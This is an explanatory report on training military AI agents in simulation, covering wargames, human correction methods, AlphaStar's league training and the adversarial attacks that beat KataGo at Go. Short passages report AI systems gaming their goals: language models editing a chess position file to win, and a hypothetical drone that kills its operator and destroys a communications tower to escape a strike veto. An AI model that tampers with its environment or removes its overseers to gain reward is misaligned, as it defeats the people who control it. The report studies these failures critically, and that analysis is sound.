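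Every alternative to a computer model also depends on some model of the enemy, even if it exists only in an officer's head. Worman and Rooney similarly count at least four parties in any contest between two people: the two themselves and each one's mental picture of the other. Such pictures can be badly wrong and are hard to examine. Ellison and Shepherd concede that two players may make the same decision for different reasons, which an observer can only infer. Programmers can at least inspect a computer model, change an assumption and run it again. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls today's wargames "costly and opaque" and recommends generative AI partly as a remedy.

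This is a good answer to anyone who would give up simulation altogether, but a weaker one to someone who objects only to fielding what the simulation produced. An officer can abandon her picture of the enemy when an aircraft does something strange, while a policy that is no longer being trained keeps applying what it learned. If evidence about the enemy is scarce, that is also a reason to be less confident in every method, including simulation.

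### Finding faults and certifying readiness

One argument for limited use is that even a crude simulator can expose possible faults. If the ship agent shoots down a simulated airliner, engineers have something to investigate. If it completes a million encounters without shooting one down, they know only that it is reliable in that simulator.

After n independent simulated runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or three in a million after a million runs. This bound applies to real encounters only if they come from the same mix of scenarios and the enemy behaves as the simulated one did.

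Simulated failures can also mislead, because the fault may lie in the simulator. Engineers would have to reproduce the failure on a test range or in a better model before changing the agent. A false alarm wastes their time, but wrongly certifying an agent as safe could lead to the loss of an airliner.

Some practitioners already keep their models within such limits. Compton and his colleagues suggest simulating likely engagements, such as a ballistic missile attack on a ship, before a game to give the umpires a range of outcomes to draw on. They also trust models to calculate which sensors can detect which forces, since that is mostly physics. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, had people play a ground battle with robotic combat vehicles, which the players often used as bait. They concluded that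 such games could help operators and engineers write realistic requirements for AI systems. This use does not require treating the game as a forecast.

Davis and Blumenthal preferred to speak of "evaluating" a combat model, because "validating" it suggests a certainty they thought nobody could reach. They wanted analysts to treat models less as "answer machines" and more as a way to explore what might happen. There is disagreement over whether checks against past battles could ever justify the word "validating".

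### Exploratory analysis

Davis turned that advice into a method in *Exploratory Analysis*, an appendix to a National Academies report. Defence planners had traditionally worked from a "point scenario", a single agreed story about how a war would begin and unfold. Davis proposes running the model across the whole range of plausible assumptions, including those about the political setting, both sides' strategies and forces, how well weapons work, the weather and the equations of combat. The analyst then looks for the combinations in which things go badly and for ways to hedge against them.

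Davis blames point scenarios, and the underlying habit he calls "the tyranny of the best estimate", for several mistakes he saw at first hand. Between 1978 and 1980, many analysts recommended abolishing light divisions because mechanised ones were more cost-effective in simulated wars in central Europe. In the 1980s, planners for the Persian Gulf concentrated so heavily on a Soviet invasion that they were unprepared for the more likely threat from Iraq.

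One assumption to vary is how the enemy thinks. In 1990 US intelligence was so sure of its view of Saddam Hussein that it dismissed the possibility that he would invade Kuwait. Davis and a colleague had built alternative models of Saddam, and by Davis's account one of them predicted both the invasion and much of what Saddam did afterwards. That is less impressive than a single correct forecast, because having several models gives several chances to be right. Davis says the models were meant to encourage planners to hedge, and for that planners only needed to take seriously the model that predicted the invasion.

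For the ship agent, engineers would list the uncertain assumptions, train several candidate policies and run each one against many combinations of their values. Six assumptions with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. Running 100 battles per combination, at the speed of the Army Research Laboratory's OpSim runs, would take about two weeks for each policy. With ten assumptions it would take 23 years. Davis therefore recommends statistical shortcuts such as the Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each assumption into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. A few hundred runs can then cover each range evenly, although they will miss many of the combinations.

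The table below applies the idea to three policies and four assumed adversaries, using invented figures. Each figure is the total penalty over 100 encounters, with 1 for a hit on the ship and 10 for a lost airliner, as before. The jamming in the fourth column makes airliners stray from their route and miss radio calls.

| Policy (invented figures) | Attacks openly (baseline) | Fakes a civilian identity | Fakes identity and follows the air route | Attacks openly and jams airliners | Worst result |
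|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the transponder | 2 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Trust the air route | 5 | 6 | 32 | 55 | 55 |
| Turn away, call by radio, fire late | 6 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Training against the baseline alone would favour the policy of trusting the transponder. If the navy could accept no penalty above 20, only the policy of turning away and firing late would stay within that limit against all four adversaries, even though it does worst against the baseline.

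An average over the columns depends on how likely each adversary is. Let w be the probability of the baseline, and suppose the other three adversaries are equally likely. The expected penalty is then 2w + 21(1 − w) for trusting the transponder and 6w + 14(1 − w) for firing late. Trusting the transponder has the lower expected penalty only if w is above about 64 per cent. The enemy can also change w, because once it notices that the ship trusts transponders, it has a reason to start faking them.

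Choosing the policy whose worst result is mildest resembles the minimax rule in game theory, which assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging move. Davis says his approach is very different. He wants planners to work out the different ways an enemy might think and what each implies for hedging. Here they might ask why an enemy would risk jamming airliners, what warning there would be, and whether a camera could distinguish a disguised attacker from a real airliner. A good answer could lower the figures in the last two columns without making the ship more willing to fire.

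*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), another RAND study, applied similar reasoning to real planning by examining which mix of munitions to buy. It used robust decision making, a method that tests a plan against a wide range of futures, identifies those in which the plan fails, and can help planners design strategies that change over time.

Human wargames still have a place, because a computer can vary only what somebody has put into the model. Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, proposes starting with a model, holding a human game to find issues and options the model neglects, and then improving the model. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, also want AI to help players understand how an uncertain or misinformed adversary might see the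 situation. In one earlier study, Davis found that creative analysts had foreseen most of the important possibilities, but computer experiments added a few valuable ones. In another, a program that generated options "mindlessly" found important ones that his team had missed.

### The proponents' reply to limited use

Proponents can object that someone must still choose whether a ship sails with the learned agent, an older automatic system or a tired crew, and nobody has certified any of these against a future enemy. On this argument, the agent only needs to do better than the alternatives against the same range of adversaries, and a simulation can test that.

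They can also point out that exploratory analysis relies on models of the enemy as much as ordinary training does. Someone has to think of the columns in the table, so an enemy that nobody imagined won't appear in any of them. Hedging also does worse if the baseline turns out to be right, because the policy of firing late then incurs three times the penalty of trusting the transponder.

Comparing the agent with a crew or an older system in a simulator is fair only if the simulator's errors affect all of them equally. They probably don't, because the agent adapted to that simulator throughout its training and the crew did not, so the agent's score is likely to be more inflated than the others. Testing the agent in a simulator built by other people, against adversaries it did not face in training, would reduce this advantage, though both simulators might still be built on the same mistaken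 assumptions about the enemy.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk a country should accept, which no experiment can settle. The rest turns on questions of fact:

- **Human judgement:** Can an expert working at a slow pace teach a machine judgement that it will still apply at full speed? The proposal for mentors depends on this.
- **New opponents:** Does a policy that has beaten many simulated opponents hold up against one that is looking for its weaknesses? Proponents expect varied practice to carry over, while sceptics expect the enemy to find a gap.
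- **Real equipment:** How much of a skill learned in simulation survives on real machines? Even sceptics tend to trust models more on physics than on enemy decisions.
- **Resemblance:** How closely do scripts, learned programs and language models match the choices of real commanders? Limited use can tolerate a poor match as long as the simulated enemy still exposes faults.
- **Proof before war:** Can past battles and exercises show that a simulation is accurate enough about an enemy to certify a weapon? Advocates of limited use think not.
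- **Speed of adaptation:** Does an enemy change its methods faster than engineers can detect the change, retrain the machine and test it again?

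## Can slowed-down play teach a machine human judgement?

The proposal for slow, expert-led scenarios depends on the assumption that lessons taught at human speed still hold when the machine acts at its own speed. For well over a decade, researchers have studied how people can teach learning agents, mostly with video games and robots. Their methods differ in what the teacher has to do and how much of the teacher's time they take.

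### Ways for a person to correct an agent

The simplest method is demonstration, in which a person plays the scenario and imitation learning trains the policy on the record. DeepMind started AlphaStar this way, with replays of human games. For the ship, an air-defence officer would play one encounter after another. This takes a lot of the officer's time, because the officer has to play every moment, including the long stretches when nothing happens.

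In the second method, the agent plays and the expert takes over when it goes wrong, then hands control back. The expert has to watch constantly but acts only occasionally. The algorithm can copy the expert's actions or treat them as extra experience for reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL, a robot-training system that much current work builds on, does some of both. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL stores each human correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the agent's own trials.

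A person can also score what the agent does. In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad". The algorithm learns to predict the score the trainer would give each action in each situation, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted score. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, extended the method to agents that see only the images on a screen. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving roughly 1,000 signals in a session. Six of the nine agents ended up better at the game than their trainers.

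The trainers usually waited two to four seconds after the throw to see how many pins fell, so the algorithm applied each score to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. An officer scoring the ship agent might have to wait much longer to see the effect of a bad turn. If she scores it straight away, her score has to account for what she expects the turn to lead to, because the agent doesn't look ahead.

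The fourth method asks the person only to choose between recorded runs. Christiano and colleagues developed it for neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The person sees two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. The algorithm gives every step a reward, adds these up to totals R(A) and R(B), and predicts the choice with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

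P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A. If the person picks B instead, training adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives B a higher probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the learned rewards.

Choosing between clips takes little effort, and one choice covers many actions. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a review, gives the clip length as one to two seconds. Nobody could judge from a two-second clip whether a ship had treated a doubtful aircraft properly, so the clips would have to be far longer. The method also needs a lot of computing, which Warnell and colleagues put at around 10 million simulated steps while the person is taking part, compared with a few thousand for their own method.

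### Robots and their teachers in 2026

Most of this year's papers on human correction concern robots that handle objects, and researchers in this area have become wary of the human teacher. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that a person's correction need not be the best possible action. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats recorded takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples. *BEE* (2026) notes that within a single movement, a person may be right about one part and wrong about another.

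Rescues can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. If a person saves a run the agent nearly ruined, the run counts as a success, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) warns that the algorithm may then rate the earlier mistakes more highly. An officer who stops the ship agent just before it fires on an airliner could teach it that locking on was a good move. One remedy, used in *Res-HIL* (2026), is to make the reward depend partly on when the person intervenes.

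The other complaint is about the human labour involved. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to detect when a robot was making no progress and steer it back. This cut human interventions by 57 per cent compared with the best existing methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent. *E2HiL* (2026) reports a smaller labour saving of 9.3 per cent from picking the most informative examples to learn from. *UniIntervene++*, from this month, uses a program to determine when and how to correct the robot, and keeps the person as a safety backstop.

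This makes sense where anyone can see whether the robot has finished its task. It is less useful for mentors, because a program that makes corrections in the officer's place can pass on only what it has already learned of her judgement. Also, none of these robots faces an opponent.

### Errors that compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) mathematically analyses a weakness of plain copying. A policy trained on an expert's play learns what to do in the situations the expert gets into. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

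Let ε be the share of the expert's situations in which the policy picks a different action, and let T be the number of steps in a run. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Compared with the expert's own play, the extra cost of copying can be as high as

T² × ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 this comes to 100, the worst possible score. A policy that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time can score that badly. Suppose it copies the expert perfectly except at the first step, where it always turns the ship the wrong way, and never gets back on course. It errs in only one of the expert's 100 situations, but every step of its own run goes wrong. The loss is usually smaller. An agent with an independent 1 per cent chance of a first mistake at each step, and no way to recover, would spend about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average.

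DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is their remedy. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert plays, and the algorithm trains a first policy to copy the play.
2. The policy plays, and the computer records every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each.
4. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

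After enough rounds the extra cost is at most about

u × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always repair a mistake for one point, u is 1 and the extra cost is about 1, compared with up to 100 for plain copying. If a repair adds five points, the extra cost is about 5. If nothing can repair the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

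The guarantee is weakest for the decision to fire, because a needless turn by the ship is easy to repair and a missile fired at an airliner is not. This is also the decision experts would most want to teach. DAgger may still help, because an expert can correct the steps that lead up to it. Both bounds also measure the policy against the expert, so a policy could meet them and still repeat her mistakes.

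Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods in both. A person was the expert for the racing game, but for Super Mario Bros. they used a planning program, which could supply actions as often as the algorithm needed them.

### What 1,000 expert hours cover

People cannot think through every decision in a million simulated encounters. If an encounter lasts 60 seconds and the agent makes 10 decisions a second, it contains 600 decisions. An expert who thinks about each for five seconds needs 50 minutes per encounter, so 1,000 hours of expert time cover 1,200 encounters, or 0.12 per cent of the million.

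The table compares the methods for the same encounter. The timings are illustrative except for the scoring rate of about one signal every 1.25 seconds, which Warnell and colleagues observed.

| What the expert does | Expert time | What the algorithm receives | Covered in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the encounter, or labels every decision in the agent's own run | 50 minutes | 600 labelled decisions | 1,200 encounters |
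| Watches at normal speed, stops once to think for 2 minutes, then steers for 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 100 labelled decisions | 20,000 encounters |
| Watches at normal speed and scores | 1 minute | 48 scores | 60,000 encounters |
| Watches two recorded runs and takes 30 seconds to choose | 2.5 minutes | 1 choice | 24,000 pairs |

Five seconds for every decision is probably too pessimistic. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded four people playing 20 Atari games, with each frame frozen until the player pressed a key. Players could hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames a second. They produced almost eight million actions in 117 hours, or about 19 a second, so pauses took up at most about 6 per cent of the time. In Frostbite, a player spent 217 milliseconds on one simple situation and 1,158 on a complicated one.

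An officer might likewise need to think hard at only a few points in an encounter. If she stopped six times for half a minute each and let the rest run at normal speed, the encounter would take four minutes, and 1,000 hours would cover 15,000 encounters, still only 1.5 per cent of the million.

### Sending experts to the right cases

Picking encounters at random would waste most of this time. If the agent mishandles a kind of encounter that turns up once in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 1,200 runs has only about an 11 per cent chance of including one.

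Like the proposed catalogue of hard cases, most selection methods look for signs that the agent is unsure. One sign is the entropy of its choice, H, the sum of −p × ln(p) over the possible actions, where p is the probability the agent gives to each action being the best. H is 0.69 if the ship agent is evenly split between calling the aircraft and firing, and 0.06 if it is 99 per cent sure of one of them. An engineer can rank a million encounters by the highest H in each and send the top 1,200 to the experts.

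Another method is to train several copies of a model and look for cases where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which the copies differed most about what the person would prefer. ThriftyDAgger, a later variant of DAgger, requests human help when a situation is unlike those in the training data or when the agent seems likely to fail.

Choosing unfamiliar encounters for the experts can catch some of the confident errors that measures of uncertainty miss, but a good deception is designed to look familiar. Several copies trained against the same simulated adversary may also make the same mistake, so it would be prudent to reserve part of the experts' time for encounters chosen at random.

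Selection and slowing can also be combined. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had 60 people use reward and punishment to train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. The dog moved slowly when its entropy (H), a measure of its uncertainty about what to do, was high, and quickly when it was low. Under one of the rules they considered, the dog slowed down whenever H was above 0.1. With two possible actions, that means whenever it was less than about 98 per cent sure which to take. People gave more feedback where the dog was unsure, and this version did better than fixed-speed dogs on several measures. The trainers were not experts and the tasks were easy, but the experiment varied the dog's speed, which few other studies have done.

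### What slowing changes

No known study measures slowed expert correction of a military agent. The closest, *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021), came partly from the US Naval Academy and used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Forty-nine students watched an agent learn and could freeze the training, step back through up to 50 recent situations and take control from there. With at most ten minutes of teaching, the agents reached a better policy sooner than agents without a teacher, and they roughly matched agents taught by computer programs. No group of students corrected the agent without freezing the training, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of slowing down from the benefit of teaching. The game also kept running while a student had control, so students had time to choose where to take over but little time to think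 about each move.

The Atari recordings offer some evidence that slower play improves what people do. In 8 of the 20 games, players who could continue for up to two hours matched or beat the world record. Their best 15-minute score at Breakout was 554, compared with 79 in an earlier collection of human play. But their best 15-minute scores at Seaquest and Hero were lower than in the earlier collection. The two collections also had different players and sometimes used different versions of the games.

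Slow play also gave more accurate records. At 60 frames a second, one player's reaction came 287 milliseconds late, so the computer paired the key press with a picture 17 frames after the one that had prompted it. An algorithm trained on this record would learn to respond to the wrong situation. Agents trained on the new recordings scored higher than those trained on older ones, but the new collection was also larger. The agents still scored far below the people they copied.

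Atari players want only to score, but the officer has to weigh an airliner against her own ship, so slowing the game may change what she decides. As Feldman and colleagues note, people find it hard to decide under stress and with incomplete information. At a desk, with half an hour for a 36-second attack, the officer feels neither the danger nor the time pressure. Her answer may be better for it, and a navy might well prefer its machine to act on her considered judgement rather than her quick reactions. She may also wait for more evidence than she would at sea, because she is in no danger while she waits. Slowing the game gives her no extra simulated time, so a ten-second radio call still uses up ten of the 36 seconds.

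Extra time also lets the officer use information that the agent lacks. She might look up airline timetables and find that no flight is due. If the agent can't observe the timetable, it will see two encounters that look identical, one in which she fired and one in which she held fire, and can at best learn how often she does each. Engineers would have to add the timetable to the agent's observations or take it away from the officer.

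### Faster simulators for pilots

Research on people has mostly sped simulations up rather than slowed them down. In above-real-time training, a flight simulator runs faster than the real aircraft would. Crane and Guckenberger, in *Above Real-Time Training Applied to Air Combat Skills*, trace the idea to engineers and test pilots at NASA in the early 1970s. *Training high performance skills using above real-time training* describes it as contrary to the intuition that the most faithful simulator trains best.

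Results have been mixed. US Air Force researchers found that a faster simulator let student F-16 pilots fit more radar practice into about the same time, and the students then did better on a test at normal speed. In an experiment by Crane, Knighten and Culpepper, novices practised a level turn on a desktop simulator. One group practised at 1.5 times and then twice normal speed, but the groups did not differ significantly on the test flights.

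These studies show that practice at the wrong speed need not ruin a skill and sometimes helps. They provide little evidence about slowed teaching, because the same pilots practised and flew the test, and they practised faster than the real task. In a mentor scheme, the officer never has to perform at full speed. A suitable experiment would have the same officers correct two copies of an agent on the same encounters, one at normal speed and the other slowed down, and then test both at full speed against deceptions neither had met.

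### Soldiers who interrupt

The proponents' best-known evidence against waiting until the fight to correct machines comes from simulations in which people controlled them live. In System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), the US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020) quotes a speaker at an Army conference, whom journalists were not allowed to name, as saying of the soldiers in charge of the swarms that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". The interruptions slowed the machines down, and he predicted that forces that hold AI to human speed will lose.

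Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* goes further, reporting that the slower units lost to companies with less human involvement. Neither account gives figures, and Breaking Defense describes the simulation as "radically simplified". They also don't record how often a soldier stopped a machine from making a mistake, so the evidence covers the drawbacks of the interruptions but not their benefits.

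A separate RAND game gives limited support. Tarraf and colleagues found that remotely operated combat vehicles were easier for an opponent to exploit than autonomous or crewed ones. Since crewed vehicles did not share the weakness, it seems to lie in the remote link more than in human control. The researchers had written the effects of jamming into the game's rules, so the outcome partly reflects their assumptions.

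The SESU speakers also objected that if people constantly tell a machine what to do, it will only do things that people can think of. This objection applies to slowed teaching too. Demonstration and DAgger both have this limit, but scoring doesn't have to, because people can recognise good moves that they could not have made themselves, as the Bowling trainers did.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, told New Scientist that the SESU result points to a slippery slope on which human oversight "will evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". According to Smithsonian magazine, he favours strict legal controls that would allow full autonomy in a few large systems and ban it in weapons aimed at people. Training in advance does not remove his worry. It would give people some influence over an unsupervised weapon, but a government could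 also use that influence to justify ending supervision.

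## What StarCraft and other game-playing agents show

Feldman and colleagues treat StarCraft II as a small version of autonomous warfare, so the programs that play it are a fair test of their argument. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map that each can only partly see. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaStar, which learned the game from human examples and a huge amount of practice against other programs. AlphaStar is now seven years old, but its developers described the training in detail and released every game it played online.

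### How AlphaStar learned

A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ choices at each step. A program that acted at random would almost never win, so it would have few successes to learn from. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues got round this with imitation learning. They trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent to predict what the person did next. Then they trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting policy outranked 84 per cent of human players before it had done any training by playing games itself.

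Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rewards were not discounted (γ was 1), so a late win counted as much as an early one. To keep the policy close to human play, the researchers penalised it when its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitation policy. In some games they also rewarded it for following an opening from a human replay.

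In a smaller version of the experiment, agents that used all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents that used none reached 149, well below the easiest bot that comes with the game. This is good evidence that human guidance can greatly reduce how much a machine has to search blindly. It provides little evidence about slow expert correction, because the people in the replays were playing ordinary games at full speed and never saw the agent.

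### The league

An agent that practises only against itself can cycle through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock will learn to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. In the smaller experiment, self-play alone produced a high rating of 1,519, but the agent won on average only 46 per cent of games against the earlier version it found hardest to beat, compared with about 70 per cent for the other methods.

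Vinyals and colleagues replaced simple self-play with a league of programs that had different goals. The main agents tried to beat all the others. Main exploiters looked for ways to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no program in the league could handle. An exploiter could be a poor player in general, as long as it found a weakness for the others to fix. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings, a habit Vinyals credited especially to the exploiters.

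Main agents played 35 per cent of their games in self-play and half against past members of the league. The other 15 per cent were mostly against old exploiters and opponents they had forgotten how to beat. When choosing past opponents, the matchmaking rule favoured the hard ones. If the agent beats an opponent in a share x of their games, that opponent gets the weight

(1 − x)^p

and its share of games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. The table works this out for a league of three opponents with p = 2. It also shows a second rule, x(1 − x), which the researchers used for agents that were struggling.

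| Agent's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

Under the first rule, the agent stops meeting opponents that it always beats. Under the second, it more often meets opponents near its own level, because an agent that loses almost every game learns little.

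An agent that trained for the best average result could ignore a rare strategy that defeats it. The first rule discourages this, and so moves training towards the worst case, much as the minimax rule would. But the worst case is only the worst opponent in the league. A league for the ship agent could turn up a deception that no designer had thought of, but only if the simulator allowed it. For example, exploiters can't learn to fake a civilian signal if the simulator gives attackers no way to do so.

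Training ran for 44 days with twelve learning agents and left almost 900 frozen players in the league. Around three million cycles, in which A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A, included at least one exploiter. Only about 200 involved main agents alone, which suggests that the main agents had mostly stopped cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

### What the matches measured

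In December 2018 an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. The conditions favoured the agent. It played only one race (type of army) on one map, and Wünsch was not playing the race he used professionally. It could also see everything its units saw at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. Critics also said it could save up its permitted actions and use them in bursts faster than any person could manage. Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use the camera.

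For the published version, the researchers made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about a tenth of a second on average to act on what it saw, and sometimes much longer to look again. It made fewer actions per minute than its human opponents, and its peak rates were far lower. Wünsch judged these conditions fair, although he was by then an author of the paper. AlphaStar could pick out targets more accurately than a person outside the camera view, but less accurately inside it. Speed doesn't seem to explain the later results, because agents with a looser limit did slightly worse in the smaller experiment. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that these agents focused on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies.

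These limits make AlphaStar's results better evidence about strategy, but no navy would impose them on a weapon. A machine that wins through faster reactions may be very useful in combat, but its owners would learn nothing about its judgement from those wins.

The final agents played anonymously on the game's official online service, 30 games with each of the three races. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Their opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which account was the machine. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with people who could play it repeatedly. If one opponent in a hundred used a strategy that always beat it, AlphaStar would still have a 74 per cent chance of not meeting such a player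 in 30 games.

AlphaStar lost one game to an unusual all-aircraft army, and Komincz said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) improved the league by giving each exploiter a particular goal. It reports that this made exploiters much better at finding flaws, so AlphaStar's own exploiters had probably missed some.

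### Exploitability

The gap between beating most opponents and being hard to beat has a mathematical definition. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy. For a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

e(π) = v − min J(π, b)

where J(π, b) is the policy's average result against opponent b, the minimum covers every possible opponent, and v is the result that perfect play would guarantee. In a fair game with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0.

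A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, this player breaks even and seems to have no weakness. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player's average result is −0.25 and the exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability can be far higher, even for a player with an excellent record. A program that always beats 99 out of 100 opponents and always loses to the other one averages 0.98 over all of them, but its exploitability is 1, the maximum in a fair game.

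StarCraft is too large for researchers to test a program against every possible opponent, so they freeze the program and train an attacker to beat it. If the attacker wins, the program's worst weakness is at least as serious as the one the attacker exploited. An attacker that loses may have missed a weakness, so its failure doesn't prove that the program has none.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI had simplified some of the rules, restricted the choice of characters and hand-coded parts of the program. That same month, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42, so at least one team won more than once. The win rate does not show whether those wins came from a repeatable weakness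 or simply from a few very good teams, a difference that would matter a great deal to a military opponent.

### The attacks on KataGo

Go provides much clearer evidence. KataGo is a freely available program that plays Go far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their best adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position in which KataGo misjudged the safety of a large group of its own stones.

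Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move helped only partly. At ten million positions per move, it still lost about 72 per cent of games to the adversary. The weakness was also simple enough for a person to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the method and then beat a top version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The same approach worked against other leading Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

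KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the dangerous positions to its training. In a study released in 2024 and published in 2025, Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested this defence and two more. The second defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91 per cent of games against the first, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one.

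Defending a Go program should have been easy, because the rules are fixed and fit on a page, both sides see the whole board, and KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself. If that much self-play can leave a weakness this large, a long winning record in a combat simulator cannot rule one out.

The attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program and consult its neural network during play. A foreign navy could do neither unless it stole the software or captured a working system. But the attack carried over to other programs, so an enemy might find a useful weakness by training against an imitation. The enemy would also have less need for a 97 per cent win rate, since one success against a warship could be enough.

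### Winning by the rules

A learning program can also win by finding a strategy that the rules permit but their designers never intended. An early example is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in a 1981 tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits and then fought the others under published rules. After simulating many battles, Eurisko produced a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. It won against people with more conventional fleets.

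The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. This time its methods included destroying its own damaged ships, because they slowed the rest of the fleet. The organisers then said they would stop holding the tournament if Lenat came back, and he stopped competing. Most of this account comes from Lenat, who estimated that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit because he had kept checking the program's ideas and discarding bad ones. Even so, the rules clearly set no penalty for losing the crews of the destroyed ships, and the program exploited that. The Army Research Laboratory's artificial commander also sacrificed units when this raised its score.

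Newer systems do this too. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat a strong chess program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, at times altered the file that stored the position instead of playing better chess.

The best-known military example of this kind is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator forbade a strike. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders. News organisations reported this as a real experiment. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a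 simulation.

The story is therefore not evidence of how often machines behave like this, although its logic is sound. Suppose the drone gains a point for each site it destroys and the operator forbids four strikes out of ten. The drone would score six points by obeying and ten by removing the operator, so it would still gain by disobeying if the penalty for harming the operator were less than four points. A heavier penalty would protect the operator but not the tower. The drone could learn this behavior only in a simulator that includes the operator and the tower as targets and ends the veto when they are hit, so it might look obedient in a simpler one.

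### Does war differ only in scale and consequences?

Feldman and colleagues' claim that StarCraft is relevant to war has some merit, since both involve hidden information, quick decisions, long-term plans and strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues make a similar claim about self-driving cars and robots, but not about weapons. David Silver, who led the AlphaStar project with Vinyals, said at the time that AlphaStar had no more military use than a chess program.

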